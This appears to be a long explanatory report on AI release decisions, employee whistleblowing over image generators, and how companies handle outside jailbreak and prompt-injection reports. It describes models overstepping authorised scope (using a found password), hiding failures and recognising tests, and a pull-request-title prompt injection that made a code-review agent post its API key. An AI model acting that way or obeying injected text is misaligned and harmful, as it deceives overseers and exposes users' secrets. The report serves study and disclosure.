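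Researchers had flagged the model's behaviour during testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal did not name the evaluations. In the fuller quotation given by Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain says the model did not reliably stay within the scope its user had authorised or tell the user what it had done.

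Each fault makes the other worse. Suppose an office manager asks the model to correct a customer's address, but her account doesn't have permission to edit the record. A well-behaved model would stop and ask her what to do. A model with the first fault might find a colleague's password in a shared folder and use it. If it also has the second fault, it would tell her only that the address is now correct, so she wouldn't learn that it had used the password.

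The model had improved in another respect. It was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Jain spoke of a trade-off, which makes sense because a model that keeps trying when something blocks its way has more opportunities to get around it.

GPT-6.1 also had an unusually good predecessor to match. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of 3 September, describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If GPT-6.1 had done so 5 per cent of the time, it would have been worse than GPT-6 Astra, even though its rate would have been about a tenth of Sol's. It is not publicly known whether this was one of the two tests.

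Sol itself had gone on sale in July despite a similar regression. OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.6 card that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent.

None of these reports names who made the final decision on GPT-6.1 Astra or says whether OpenAI kept the model for further training. Astra was the only 6.1 model that OpenAI shelved. The company published a safety card for GPT-6.1 Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 26 October, and also sold GPT-6.1 Sol. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but sets an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. By that reasoning, a model that misses the bar for release could still be good enough for OpenAI's own staff to use.

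### GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, with standard prices for developers 20 per cent below those of GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra meant a wait of several weeks for customers. It is unclear how much of the shelved model went into its replacement.

One of the two faults persisted. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both 6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a report by The New Stack that the new Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. The comparison is probably with GPT-6 Astra, though Owen could not tell from the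 headline. The importance of the doubling also depends on the starting rate, since a rise from 1 to 2 per cent would matter much less to a programmer than one from 20 to 40 per cent.

OpenAI may have judged the fault milder in 6.2 than in 6.1, or may have been satisfied that the new model stayed within its scope. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests instructions for developers who want it to pause less often. This behaviour is nearly the opposite of what was criticised in GPT-6.1, but a user guide is weaker evidence than a test, and OpenAI has published no direct comparison of the two models.

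OpenAI may have changed what it measures because of GPT-6.1 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 7 October, nine days after OpenAI confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, includes a test called "Blocker Deception". Judging by its name, the test checks whether a model is honest about what stopped it. The GPT-6 Astra card of 3 September has no section with that title. The timing fits a response to GPT-6.1, though OpenAI could already have been preparing the test or have renamed an older one.

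OpenAI also noticed that the 6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, so before releasing them it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Zvi considers this only a partial remedy. He also points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better in tests than in deployment could meet any threshold OpenAI sets, so scores equal to GPT-6 Astra's are less reassuring than they seem.

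### Why some findings stopped a release

Measurements seem to have helped the testers at Meta and those who tested GPT-6.1. The GPT-4o testers had only an impression that the model was "slightly off" to set against users' ratings. That impression was a better guide than the figures that outweighed it, but a manager who blocked the launch would have had to defend it to colleagues who had data. A failure rate is easier to defend because other people can check it and compare it with the previous model's. Even so, measured regressions did not stop the release of GPT-5.6 or GPT-6.2.

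Managers can't block every launch that makes a tester uneasy, because experienced testers will find something odd in most new versions. A workable rule would let a tester's concern delay a launch long enough to investigate it. OpenAI went further in May 2025, when it promised that a qualitative signal could block a launch by itself. The GPT-6.1 decision doesn't show whether the company would do this, because the researchers also had test scores.

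Neither company has published a preset limit that would have decided any of the three cases. OpenAI's risk framework sets thresholds for cyber, biological and self-improvement capabilities, but crossing one calls for stronger safeguards and need not prevent a release. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at the High level for self-improvement. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, about a week before the GPT-4o update, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A researcher at another organisation, who spoke to Fortune anonymously, thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, partly because it is hard to test for before release.

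His point about testing applies to sycophancy too. A threshold on a bad test might block a sound model or, as with the A/B test of GPT-4o, reassure everyone about a faulty one. Setting a limit beforehand helps mainly because testers don't have to win an argument in launch week. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests that OpenAI had some such standard for GPT-6.1, but outsiders don't know what it was, so they cannot tell whether the company applied the same one to GPT-6.2.

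It is harder to tell who had the authority to stop a launch. OpenAI writes that "we" decided to release GPT-4o, and Meta didn't say in its reply who cancelled its chatbot. In the GPT-6.1 case, the head of safety systems explained the decision to the press and cited the model's behaviour, which was not a formal ground for blocking a launch in April 2025. This is consistent with the promised change in the review process, but it doesn't prove that Jain could have stopped the launch over the objections of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

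Recent events probably made the decision easier. Since July, OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, and days before the announcement the company had halted some training of its top models on tasks that used external tools. A new model that went beyond its instructions and misreported its actions would have had the kind of fault already in the news. GPT-5.6 had gone on sale before those break-ins became public. OpenAI may have changed its standards because it had learned how dangerous overstepping was, because another scandal would have done it more harm, or both.

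Stopping also did fairly little harm to OpenAI's business, though the announcement embarrassed the company on the eve of its conference. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so customers had new models to use while they waited. The decision would have been stronger evidence of restraint if a competitor had been ahead and OpenAI had had nothing else ready.

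### Which decisions become public

Companies have good reason to publicise the launches they stop and keep quiet about the warnings they overrule. In its reply to the New Mexico testimony, Meta presented its red-team results as a success. In August 2026 OpenAI itself told Axios about an earlier hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was expanding its tests of GPT-6 Astra and pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later.

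The three cases only partly fit this objection. The Journal reported the news about GPT-6.1 before OpenAI confirmed it, and a lawsuit revealed Meta's figures. OpenAI volunteered the account of the GPT-4o testers, but only after users had noticed the flattery and the company had withdrawn the update. Its system cards also report regressions in models it went on to sell, although it could have left those regressions out.

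But a system card reports test results without the argument that followed them. The GPT-5.6 card reports that the model overstepped more often than its predecessor, but not whether anyone at OpenAI wanted to hold it back. If a manager overrules a tester's objection and nothing goes visibly wrong, the public will probably never hear of it. The known cases therefore show that a warning can stop a launch, but they cannot show how often that happens.

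## Staff warnings about image generators at Microsoft and xAI

Two disputes over staff warnings about image generators became public. At Microsoft, an engineer spent three months reporting harmful pictures before he wrote to a regulator. At the social network X, former employees say safety staff warned management about sexual images of real people before Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, produced them in huge numbers. In both cases, the restrictions visible to users came after the publicity.

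### Shane Jones's reports to Microsoft

Copilot Designer was a Microsoft tool that used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model to make pictures from written descriptions. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested it in his free time, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*. He told Microsoft's board that he worked on red teaming.

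On 1 December 2023 Jones told his managers that he had found a way round DALL-E 3's guardrails. They sent him to Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The security team replied the same day, in a message that GeekWire published, that it monitored the company's network and accounts, that his report didn't seem to affect either, and that he should try OpenAI's website. It then closed the case. The reply was sensible for a team that looks for network intruders, but it left nobody at Microsoft to judge how serious the failure was in a product Microsoft sold.

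Jones sent the details to OpenAI on 9 December and says he heard nothing back. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3, and told his managers about it. His own manager soon replied that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would explain why later. Jones deleted it, and says he asked repeatedly over the next month for an explanation but never got one.

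In late January 2024, fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members often used Microsoft Designer, though it was unclear which tool had made these images. Microsoft said it had strengthened its safety systems as a precaution. On 30 January, Jones wrote to two senators, a congressman and the attorney general of Washington state. He asked for a government system that would let employees of AI companies report risks without fear of retaliation.

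Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated and that Jones's technique did not bypass their safety filters. Microsoft added that one of its senior product leaders had passed his report to OpenAI. Neither company addressed a second problem Jones had found by then, which was that Copilot Designer also produced harmful images for users who weren't trying to bypass its filters.

He set out that finding on 6 March 2024 in letters to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. CNN reported that he had collected more than 200 "concerning images". The prompt "car accident" alone sometimes produced a sexualised woman among the wreckage. Other pictures showed violence, or teenagers drinking and taking drugs. Jones told Khan that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and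 that the company "refused that recommendation" (Engadget, *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*). If Microsoft would not withdraw it, he wanted the company to market it only to adults.

A better fix may already have existed. In *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024), Jones said that the core fault lay in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT used the same model with its own safeguards, which dealt with many of the problems. If so, Microsoft could have asked OpenAI for those safeguards without waiting for a new model.

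Microsoft replied that it appreciated Jones's work and had advised him to use its "robust internal reporting channels". He had used one on 1 December, and his case was closed within a day. The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter and declined to say more.

### What Microsoft blocked

By 11 March, five days after the letters, Copilot was blocking several prompts that the broadcaster CNBC had described. Stuff (2024) confirmed blocks on "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* cites CNBC's finding that the tool also refused to draw teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, and reports that Microsoft could now suspend users who kept asking for banned content. A Microsoft spokesperson told CNBC that the company was continuously monitoring the system and adding controls.

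Reporters could still reproduce other failures. CNBC got pictures of car accidents with pools of blood and mutilated faces. When its reporters typed "automobile accident", the tool drew women in lacy clothing sitting on wrecked cars. The tool refused the same two words from Windows Central's reporter, but produced several pictures when he then asked, "can you generate an image of an automobile accident".

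None of his pictures included women in lacy clothing. This is weak evidence that Microsoft had fixed that fault. Jones had described it as random, so it could easily be absent from a few pictures.

A different reporter had sent Microsoft's public relations agency offensive pictures that the tool made from the prompt "jewish boss", and the agency answered that Microsoft was investigating. A month later, in April 2024, the prompt still almost always produced stereotypes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's Copilot image tool generates ugly Jewish stereotypes*.

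The blocks also stopped harmless requests. A student who wanted a poster for a school debate on abortion could no longer name either side in the prompt. Microsoft acknowledged in Copilot's refusal notice that the system sometimes blocked safe content by mistake.

Microsoft has not said that the coverage prompted the changes, and may already have been working on them. But Jones had been reporting for 96 days when the letters came out, and prompts that had worked until then stopped working within a week.

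### Warnings inside X and xAI

The evidence about xAI comes mainly from former employees, most of them anonymous. For *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin obtained internal documents and interviewed more than half a dozen people who had worked at X or xAI. Two sources said that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities and that such images might be illegal. X, xAI and Elon Musk, who controls both companies, did not respond to the reporters' detailed questions.

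X's staff also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. Grok belonged to xAI, but the pictures appeared on X, so a warning could reach people who had no power to change the model. Jones had faced a similar problem between Microsoft and OpenAI.

X could not rely on its existing filters alone to catch child sexual abuse material made with Grok. Platforms usually find such material by comparing each upload with a database of known illegal images. If somebody has Grok remove the clothes from an ordinary photograph, the result is a new picture with no match in the database.

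For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team worked on preventing major harms such as cyberweapons, and a small group of senior leaders handled much of the other safety work. Three of those leaders announced in early December that they were leaving. One worker on Grok's image generator said they had often seen requests to "undress" somebody since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that staff could see the failure for months.

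Musk was pressing to make Grok more popular, and measured success partly by how many seconds users spent talking to it. In December xAI built its editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter a picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 per cent higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December. Management was getting the growth it wanted during the scandal, which may have made a broad restriction harder to accept.

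### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former xAI employee, criticises the company's attitude to safety in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026), which his lawyers filed in California on 9 June. Kim says he complained in December 2024, after xAI released an image model, that safety work had too few resources. He says he later warned about racial and political bias and about help with bombs or bioweapons. He alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless" and fired him on 15 September 2025, in the week Kim was due to present his findings to the company's leaders. Ba, who left in February 2026, had led both safety and research at xAI, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026).

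Kim's lawyers cite the sexualised images as proof that he was right, but he does not claim to have warned about edited photographs of real people. His account mainly backs up reports that the safety team was small and poorly supported, and it is one side of a lawsuit. xAI and its owner SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). Kim says that Musk expected proper safety tests and that Ba ignored his instructions, whereas the Post's sources blame Musk's own push for users.

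### Grok's restrictions and the retests

xAI at first called the images of minors an "isolated" lapse and promised urgent fixes, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). In the second week of January it limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such pictures, and a payment record makes a user easier to trace. It did not change what a subscriber could make, and critics accused the company of charging for abuse.

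On Wednesday 14 January, X announced wider rules. The main one blocked all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also announced a geoblock (a restriction based on the user's location) on generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where such pictures are illegal. The company said it would remove posts that contained non-consensual nudity or child sexual abuse, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

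The rules depended on whether a user tagged the Grok account in a public post, opened the Grok tab inside X or used the separate Grok app. Gizmodo concluded that X had added layers of limited restrictions without fixing the problem across the platform. For example, if a man tags the Grok account and asks it to undress a colleague in her holiday photograph, the new block should stop him. In the app, the result could depend on the country he is in, and he could send a picture made where it is legal to people anywhere.

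Journalists began testing the same evening. Molla reports in *X says it's stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis* that she could still edit a picture without a subscription, although X had just repeated that only subscribers could. Her test showed that the subscriber limit was not fully enforced, but it did not test the block on undressing, since she asked only for the woman in the picture to look younger and the woman did not seem to be real. The next day The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the undressing block was not yet working either. A new rule may take time to reach every server, so tests in the first hours can make a fix look worse than it is.

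The Washington Post later found that users in the United States could still use the Grok app to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. This may have been consistent with the announced policy, under which X promised a geoblock only where such images were illegal.

The most thorough retest, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), was published on 3 February, almost three weeks after the announcement. Nine reporters told Grok that the people in their prompts had not consented, and it still produced sexualised images in some cases. It also edited photographs after the reporters had told it that the subjects were abuse victims, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images on the same scale. The restrictions had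 therefore reduced publicly visible abuse, but users could still get much the same images in private.

Stopping the flood of public posts protected the people in the photographs, because a public post can humiliate someone in front of thousands of strangers. But a private picture can still be used for blackmail, and it is much harder for a researcher or regulator to count.

As far as outsiders can tell, regulators affected the timing more than staff did. California's attorney general, the British communications regulator Ofcom and the European Commission all opened investigations. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, the day Reuters published its retest, and that Washington largely stood aside.

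Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal. He said "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, and that if so, "we fix the bug immediately". This explanation fits a jailbreak better than most of this case, where users asked Grok in plain words to show someone in a bikini and it did. Calling the images a bug also leaves out product decisions, such as opening the editing tools to every account on X.

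xAI has since advertised for more safety staff, including people to build models that detect abusive content. The February retest is too old to show how Grok behaves in late 2026, and xAI did not publish success rates from before and after its changes that could fill the gap.

### Why companies block terms first

A company facing reporters and regulators has to show quickly that it has done something. Blocking a term is the fastest fix, and it doesn't depend on another company changing its model. A reporter who types the published prompt then sees a refusal. Managers can also predict fairly well how the block will affect customers, since most never type "four twenty" into an image generator.

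Blocking individual prompts works best on prompts the press has already printed. If an engineer finds 40 prompts that produce harmful pictures and a newspaper prints five, the company can block those five and pass every test readers are likely to try. The other 35 still work, and so do rewordings of the first five, as CNBC's test with "automobile accident" showed.

Blocking words in prompts also works poorly when the request is harmless. The prompt "car accident" can produce a half-dressed woman the user didn't ask for, probably because the model learned an association between the two in training. With word blocking alone, the company can either block every word for a crash, including for people who need an accurate picture of one, or leave the fault in place. A classifier that examines the finished picture would catch more of these failures, and retraining might weaken the association, but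 these fixes are slower and their success is harder to show in a screenshot.

Grok's problem was different because the harm was clear from the request itself. A block on undressing real people addresses the cause much more directly than banning the word "bikini" would, provided that it covers every way of accessing the model. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, welcomed the new limits but objected that such protection comes only after the abuse.

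A hurried change can also make the model worse. Kim alleges that xAI tried to correct a supposed political bias in Grok with clumsy instructions, without changing the underlying training, and that this led Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025. xAI blamed faulty code.

### Legal protection for employees

Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, so an employee who reports a failure depends on specific exceptions for protection. California has two relevant ones. Its general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is the basis of Kim's main claim. The other is SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, which came into force on 1 January 2026. The European Union extended its Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection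 Act in May 2025, but it does not appear to have passed.

| Measure | Whom it protects | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | A suspected breach of a law or regulation | Public authorities, or people in the company with power over the employee or the problem |
| California, SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to act |
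| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | A breach of EU law in the areas covered, now including the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and the public under certain conditions |
| US federal bill | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law on AI, a serious danger to the public, or a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology | Federal authorities, Congress, or people in the company with the power to act |

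SB 53 would do little for somebody in Jones's position. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Offensive pictures would not meet that definition, however many there are. The worker who saw Grok comply with requests to undress people would probably also fail the first condition, because labelling images is not managing critical safety risks.

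Kim's warnings about bioweapons fit SB 53 better, and he had moved to the safety team full time in July 2025. But xAI dismissed him more than three months before the law took effect. Under section 1102.5, he has to show that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI was breaking the law, so his lawyers cite statutes on weapons information and discrimination. If management had punished X's safety staff, they would have had a simpler case because they had warned about sexual images of children that might be illegal. An employee who reports something dangerous but lawful has much less legal protection. The federal bill would narrow that gap by covering serious dangers to public safety even where no law forbids them.

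Going public is riskier still, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists the press among those who may receive a report. The EU directive protects public disclosure if the employee has first reported to an authority and seen no proper action, usually within three months, or has good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. Jones posted his letter to OpenAI's board 13 days after his first report, so under the European rules he would probably have needed to argue that the danger was imminent or that the authorities would not have dealt with the matter properly.

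These laws mainly protect the employee's job and do not oblige the company to fix what the employee found. The largest developers covered by SB 53 must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and the EU directive requires feedback, normally within three months. Either rule would have improved on the silence Jones describes, but a company could meet both by telling the employee that it had decided to change nothing.

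## Reports from outside researchers: who accepts them, and on what terms

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who works for the AI safety nonprofit MATS Research, sent xAI a universal jailbreak. The company's bug bounty did not accept problems with the model itself and directed such reports to a safety email address, which he used. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had explained step by step how to build a massively destructive chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he received only an automated reply.

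xAI, now called SpaceXAI, may still have acted on the email. An engineer could have reproduced the jailbreak and trained a classifier on it without telling anyone outside. Barton-Cooper could have checked only by trying the jailbreak again, and such probing breaks developers' usage policies. He couldn't safely publish it either, because any reader could have used the method before xAI blocked it. Whistleblower laws would hardly have helped, since they mostly protect people who work for the company.

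### What each company accepts

The table compares the main channels in 2026. The details of OpenAI's two public bounties come mostly from its own announcements. The other rows are based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's 3 August description, and companies may have changed their terms since then.

| Channel | What it accepts | Who may report | Payment | Secrecy and publication | Severity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
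| OpenAI, security bounty | Conventional software flaws | Anyone | Up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product, or $100,000 for an exceptional one, before bonuses | Hacktron published its report after the fix | By OpenAI, starting from a public scale (2023 terms) |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Prompt injection, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account bans, but not jailbreaks | Anyone, on application | Yes | No terms in the launch announcement | By OpenAI |
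| OpenAI, private campaigns | Jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants | Yes | NDA covers all findings | By OpenAI, on a rubric that participants don't see |
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | The same kinds of jailbreak | Accepted applicants | Yes | NDA, and publication only with consent | By Anthropic, on a rubric that participants don't see |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No NDA, and publication at an agreed time | By Anthropic, which has published a draft scale |
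| Google | Jailbreaks only through feedback buttons in its products | Any user | None | No NDA reported | None published |
| Meta | Conventional flaws only | No route for jailbreaks | None for jailbreaks | Not applicable | None published |
| xAI | Jailbreaks only by email | Anyone | None for jailbreaks | No NDA reported | None published |

Google has buttons for marking an answer as unsafe or reporting it as illegal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both and found no place to describe how a jailbreak works, so a user can report one bad answer but can't easily explain that the same jailbreak would produce many more.

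Anthropic sets different disclosure terms for cyber and weapons jailbreaks. A person who finds a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 may publish it once the timing is settled and may also tell other developers whose models it affects. A person who reports a weapons jailbreak through the bounty needs permission to do either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the open terms of the cyber programme to outside pressure, because Anthropic set it up after the government order against Fable 5. There could also be a safety reason, since nobody can recall a nerve agent recipe once a jailbroken model has given it out, while a software company can patch a flaw that the model has found.

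OpenAI's safety bounty, announced on 25 March (OpenAI, 2026), extends somewhat beyond ordinary security. It pays for prompt injections that hijack an agent such as ChatGPT Agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Ines's newsletter, which got the email assistant to forward an invoice in 7 of 20 trials, would not qualify. Yet at that rate, an attacker who sent it to 10,000 customers would collect about 3,500 invoices. The rule spares engineers from chasing attacks they can't reproduce, but it tests how easy a finding is to check rather than how much harm it could do.

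A valid report must also point to a problem that OpenAI can fix in a clear set of steps. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes OpenAI saying that it pays for bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". This is a reasonable way to run a bounty, but it steers researchers towards failures that have a quick patch. Someone who shows that the model itself confuses data with instructions may earn nothing, even though that problem may be more important.

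### Why finders and developers keep quiet

The NDAs for the private programmes still apply after a flaw is fixed. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, it is unclear whether the finder may warn that competitor. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and later read Amazon's report on Fable 5, asks why anyone would accept such terms "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them" when payment is uncertain.

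A finder who refuses to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) can post the jailbreak on X, where followers see the screenshots the same day and the finder gets the credit, as Pliny the Liberator did with Fable 5. A bounty participant may wait weeks for a rating, lose the argument about severity and then be unable to tell anyone what happened. When OpenAI launched a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, Hacker News commenters made much the same complaint, adding that participants have no recourse if the company rejects their reports. The comments don't show how many skilled people stayed away, but at least one commenter wrote that the work suited him and that the NDA was a lot to ask.

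Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

A developer's lawyers have their own reason to prefer silence. In 2024 legal scholars warned that a company may avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". In New Mexico's case against Meta, the attorney general's expert used the company's red-team results against it. If a developer confirms in writing that a jailbreak works and somebody later uses it in an attack, the victims' lawyers will ask why the developer took so long to fix it.

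In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. It withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start.

Ignoring a report is a poor legal defence. Barton-Cooper still has his email and the automated reply, and a court might judge a company that never read a warning more harshly than one that read it and acted slowly. There is no evidence that xAI's lawyers were involved in the lack of a further reply. xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025 and could simply have missed the email.

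Whether anybody reads a report often depends on personal contacts. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release, and he knows people at most of those developers. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper say that developers dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. But in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI credits its red teaming of GPT-5, and its disclosure of a test on harmful persuasion, with fixes at OpenAI and Google. A researcher without contacts at these companies would have had to send the same results to a general address.

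### The developers' case

Developers do have good reasons to control when a jailbreak becomes public. Turning a description of a software flaw into an attack takes some skill, whereas people can often copy a jailbreak prompt and use it at once. Publication can be dangerous even after a fix, because the underlying trick often still works in new words. FAR.AI's researchers say in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) that they rewrote public jailbreaks before using them in their tests because developers patch the exact versions that circulate widely. If the teacher published her novelist prompt after the fix, other people could reword it, or try the original on another company's chatbot.

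That argument supports keeping the prompt secret for longer than a software company would keep a bug secret, but it doesn't justify forbidding a finder to say that she broke a model in May and that the company took four months to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an NDA that covers full prompts and harmful answers but lets the finder describe the work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay.

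An open channel also attracts weak reports. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a month, ten of which describe real failures, and an engineer needs half an hour for each. Triage takes 500 hours, about the working time of three full-time engineers, and 495 of those hours are spent on the other 990 reports. Reports on weapons are harder to assess, because the engineer may need a chemist to judge whether the model's answer would work. Restricting the programme to accepted applicants reduces this work and keeps strangers from collecting dangerous answers while claiming to do research. AI tools are likely to increase the number of both good and bad reports.

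Google doubts that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long, cross-disciplinary work. OpenAI once reasoned similarly. According to CyberMaterial's *OpenAI Bug Bounty* (2023), the company excluded jailbreaks from its first bounty, which paid $200 to $20,000, and sent model safety issues to a separate form because it said they might need substantial research and a broader approach.

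This is a good reason not to promise a fix within 90 days, but it only weakly justifies refusing the report. Google would need to know about the jailbreaks to plan the long-term work, and could block the reported class of jailbreaks in the meantime. A company could offer a private form and an acknowledgement without promising money or a date for a fix.

### A critical flaw that earned $100

Prompt injection falls between the two kinds of report, because tricking the model exploits a model failure, while the resulting data theft is an ordinary security problem. On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, which he had worked on with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security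 Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

Programmers use GitHub to store code and propose changes to it, called pull requests. Anthropic's tool reads a pull request and comments on security problems. To do this it holds an API key, a secret code that lets it use Claude on the customer's account. Guan opened a pull request and typed an instruction into the title. The tool read the title, followed the instruction and posted its own key as a comment on the page, where he could copy it without needing a server of his own. GitHub's default settings withhold secrets from some pull requests that outsiders submit, so not every project that used such tools was exposed.

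ThreatCluster reproduces Guan's account of Anthropic's response. The company rated the flaw Critical on CVSS, first at 9.3 out of 10 and then at 9.4. It told him that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It then stopped the tool from running one command, `ps`, added security advice to the documentation and paid him $100.

The `ps` command lists the programs running on a computer and can also show the settings they started with, including keys. Blocking it is a narrow quick patch, because an attacker may be able to get the same information through a different command. The underlying problem is that the tool reads text from strangers while it holds a secret and can run commands. Under David C's rule, a tool reading a stranger's pull request should have no more privileges than the stranger, which would mean taking away the key, the commands or both.

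Anthropic's reason is defensible in itself. If nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, it is more honest to tell customers that the tool doesn't protect against it than to sell them a filter that will fail. Customers can then run the tool only on changes from people they trust. But this works only if they know about the limit before they install it. The software vendor Waxell writes that none of the three companies issued a CVE number or a public advisory, so people running older versions were not told to update or change their settings.

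All three companies paid small bounties. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports $100 from Anthropic, $1,337 from Google and $500 from GitHub. Google's payment suggests that its objection to jailbreak reports doesn't extend to an injection that steals a customer's credentials. Anthropic's payment is unusually low for a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4, which is near the top of the scale. CVSS rates what an attacker could do, whereas the size of a bounty depends on what a company wants people to look for. Anthropic called the weakness a known limit of the design, so it could accept that the flaw was critical and still treat it as something it had not asked anyone to find.

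### Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI

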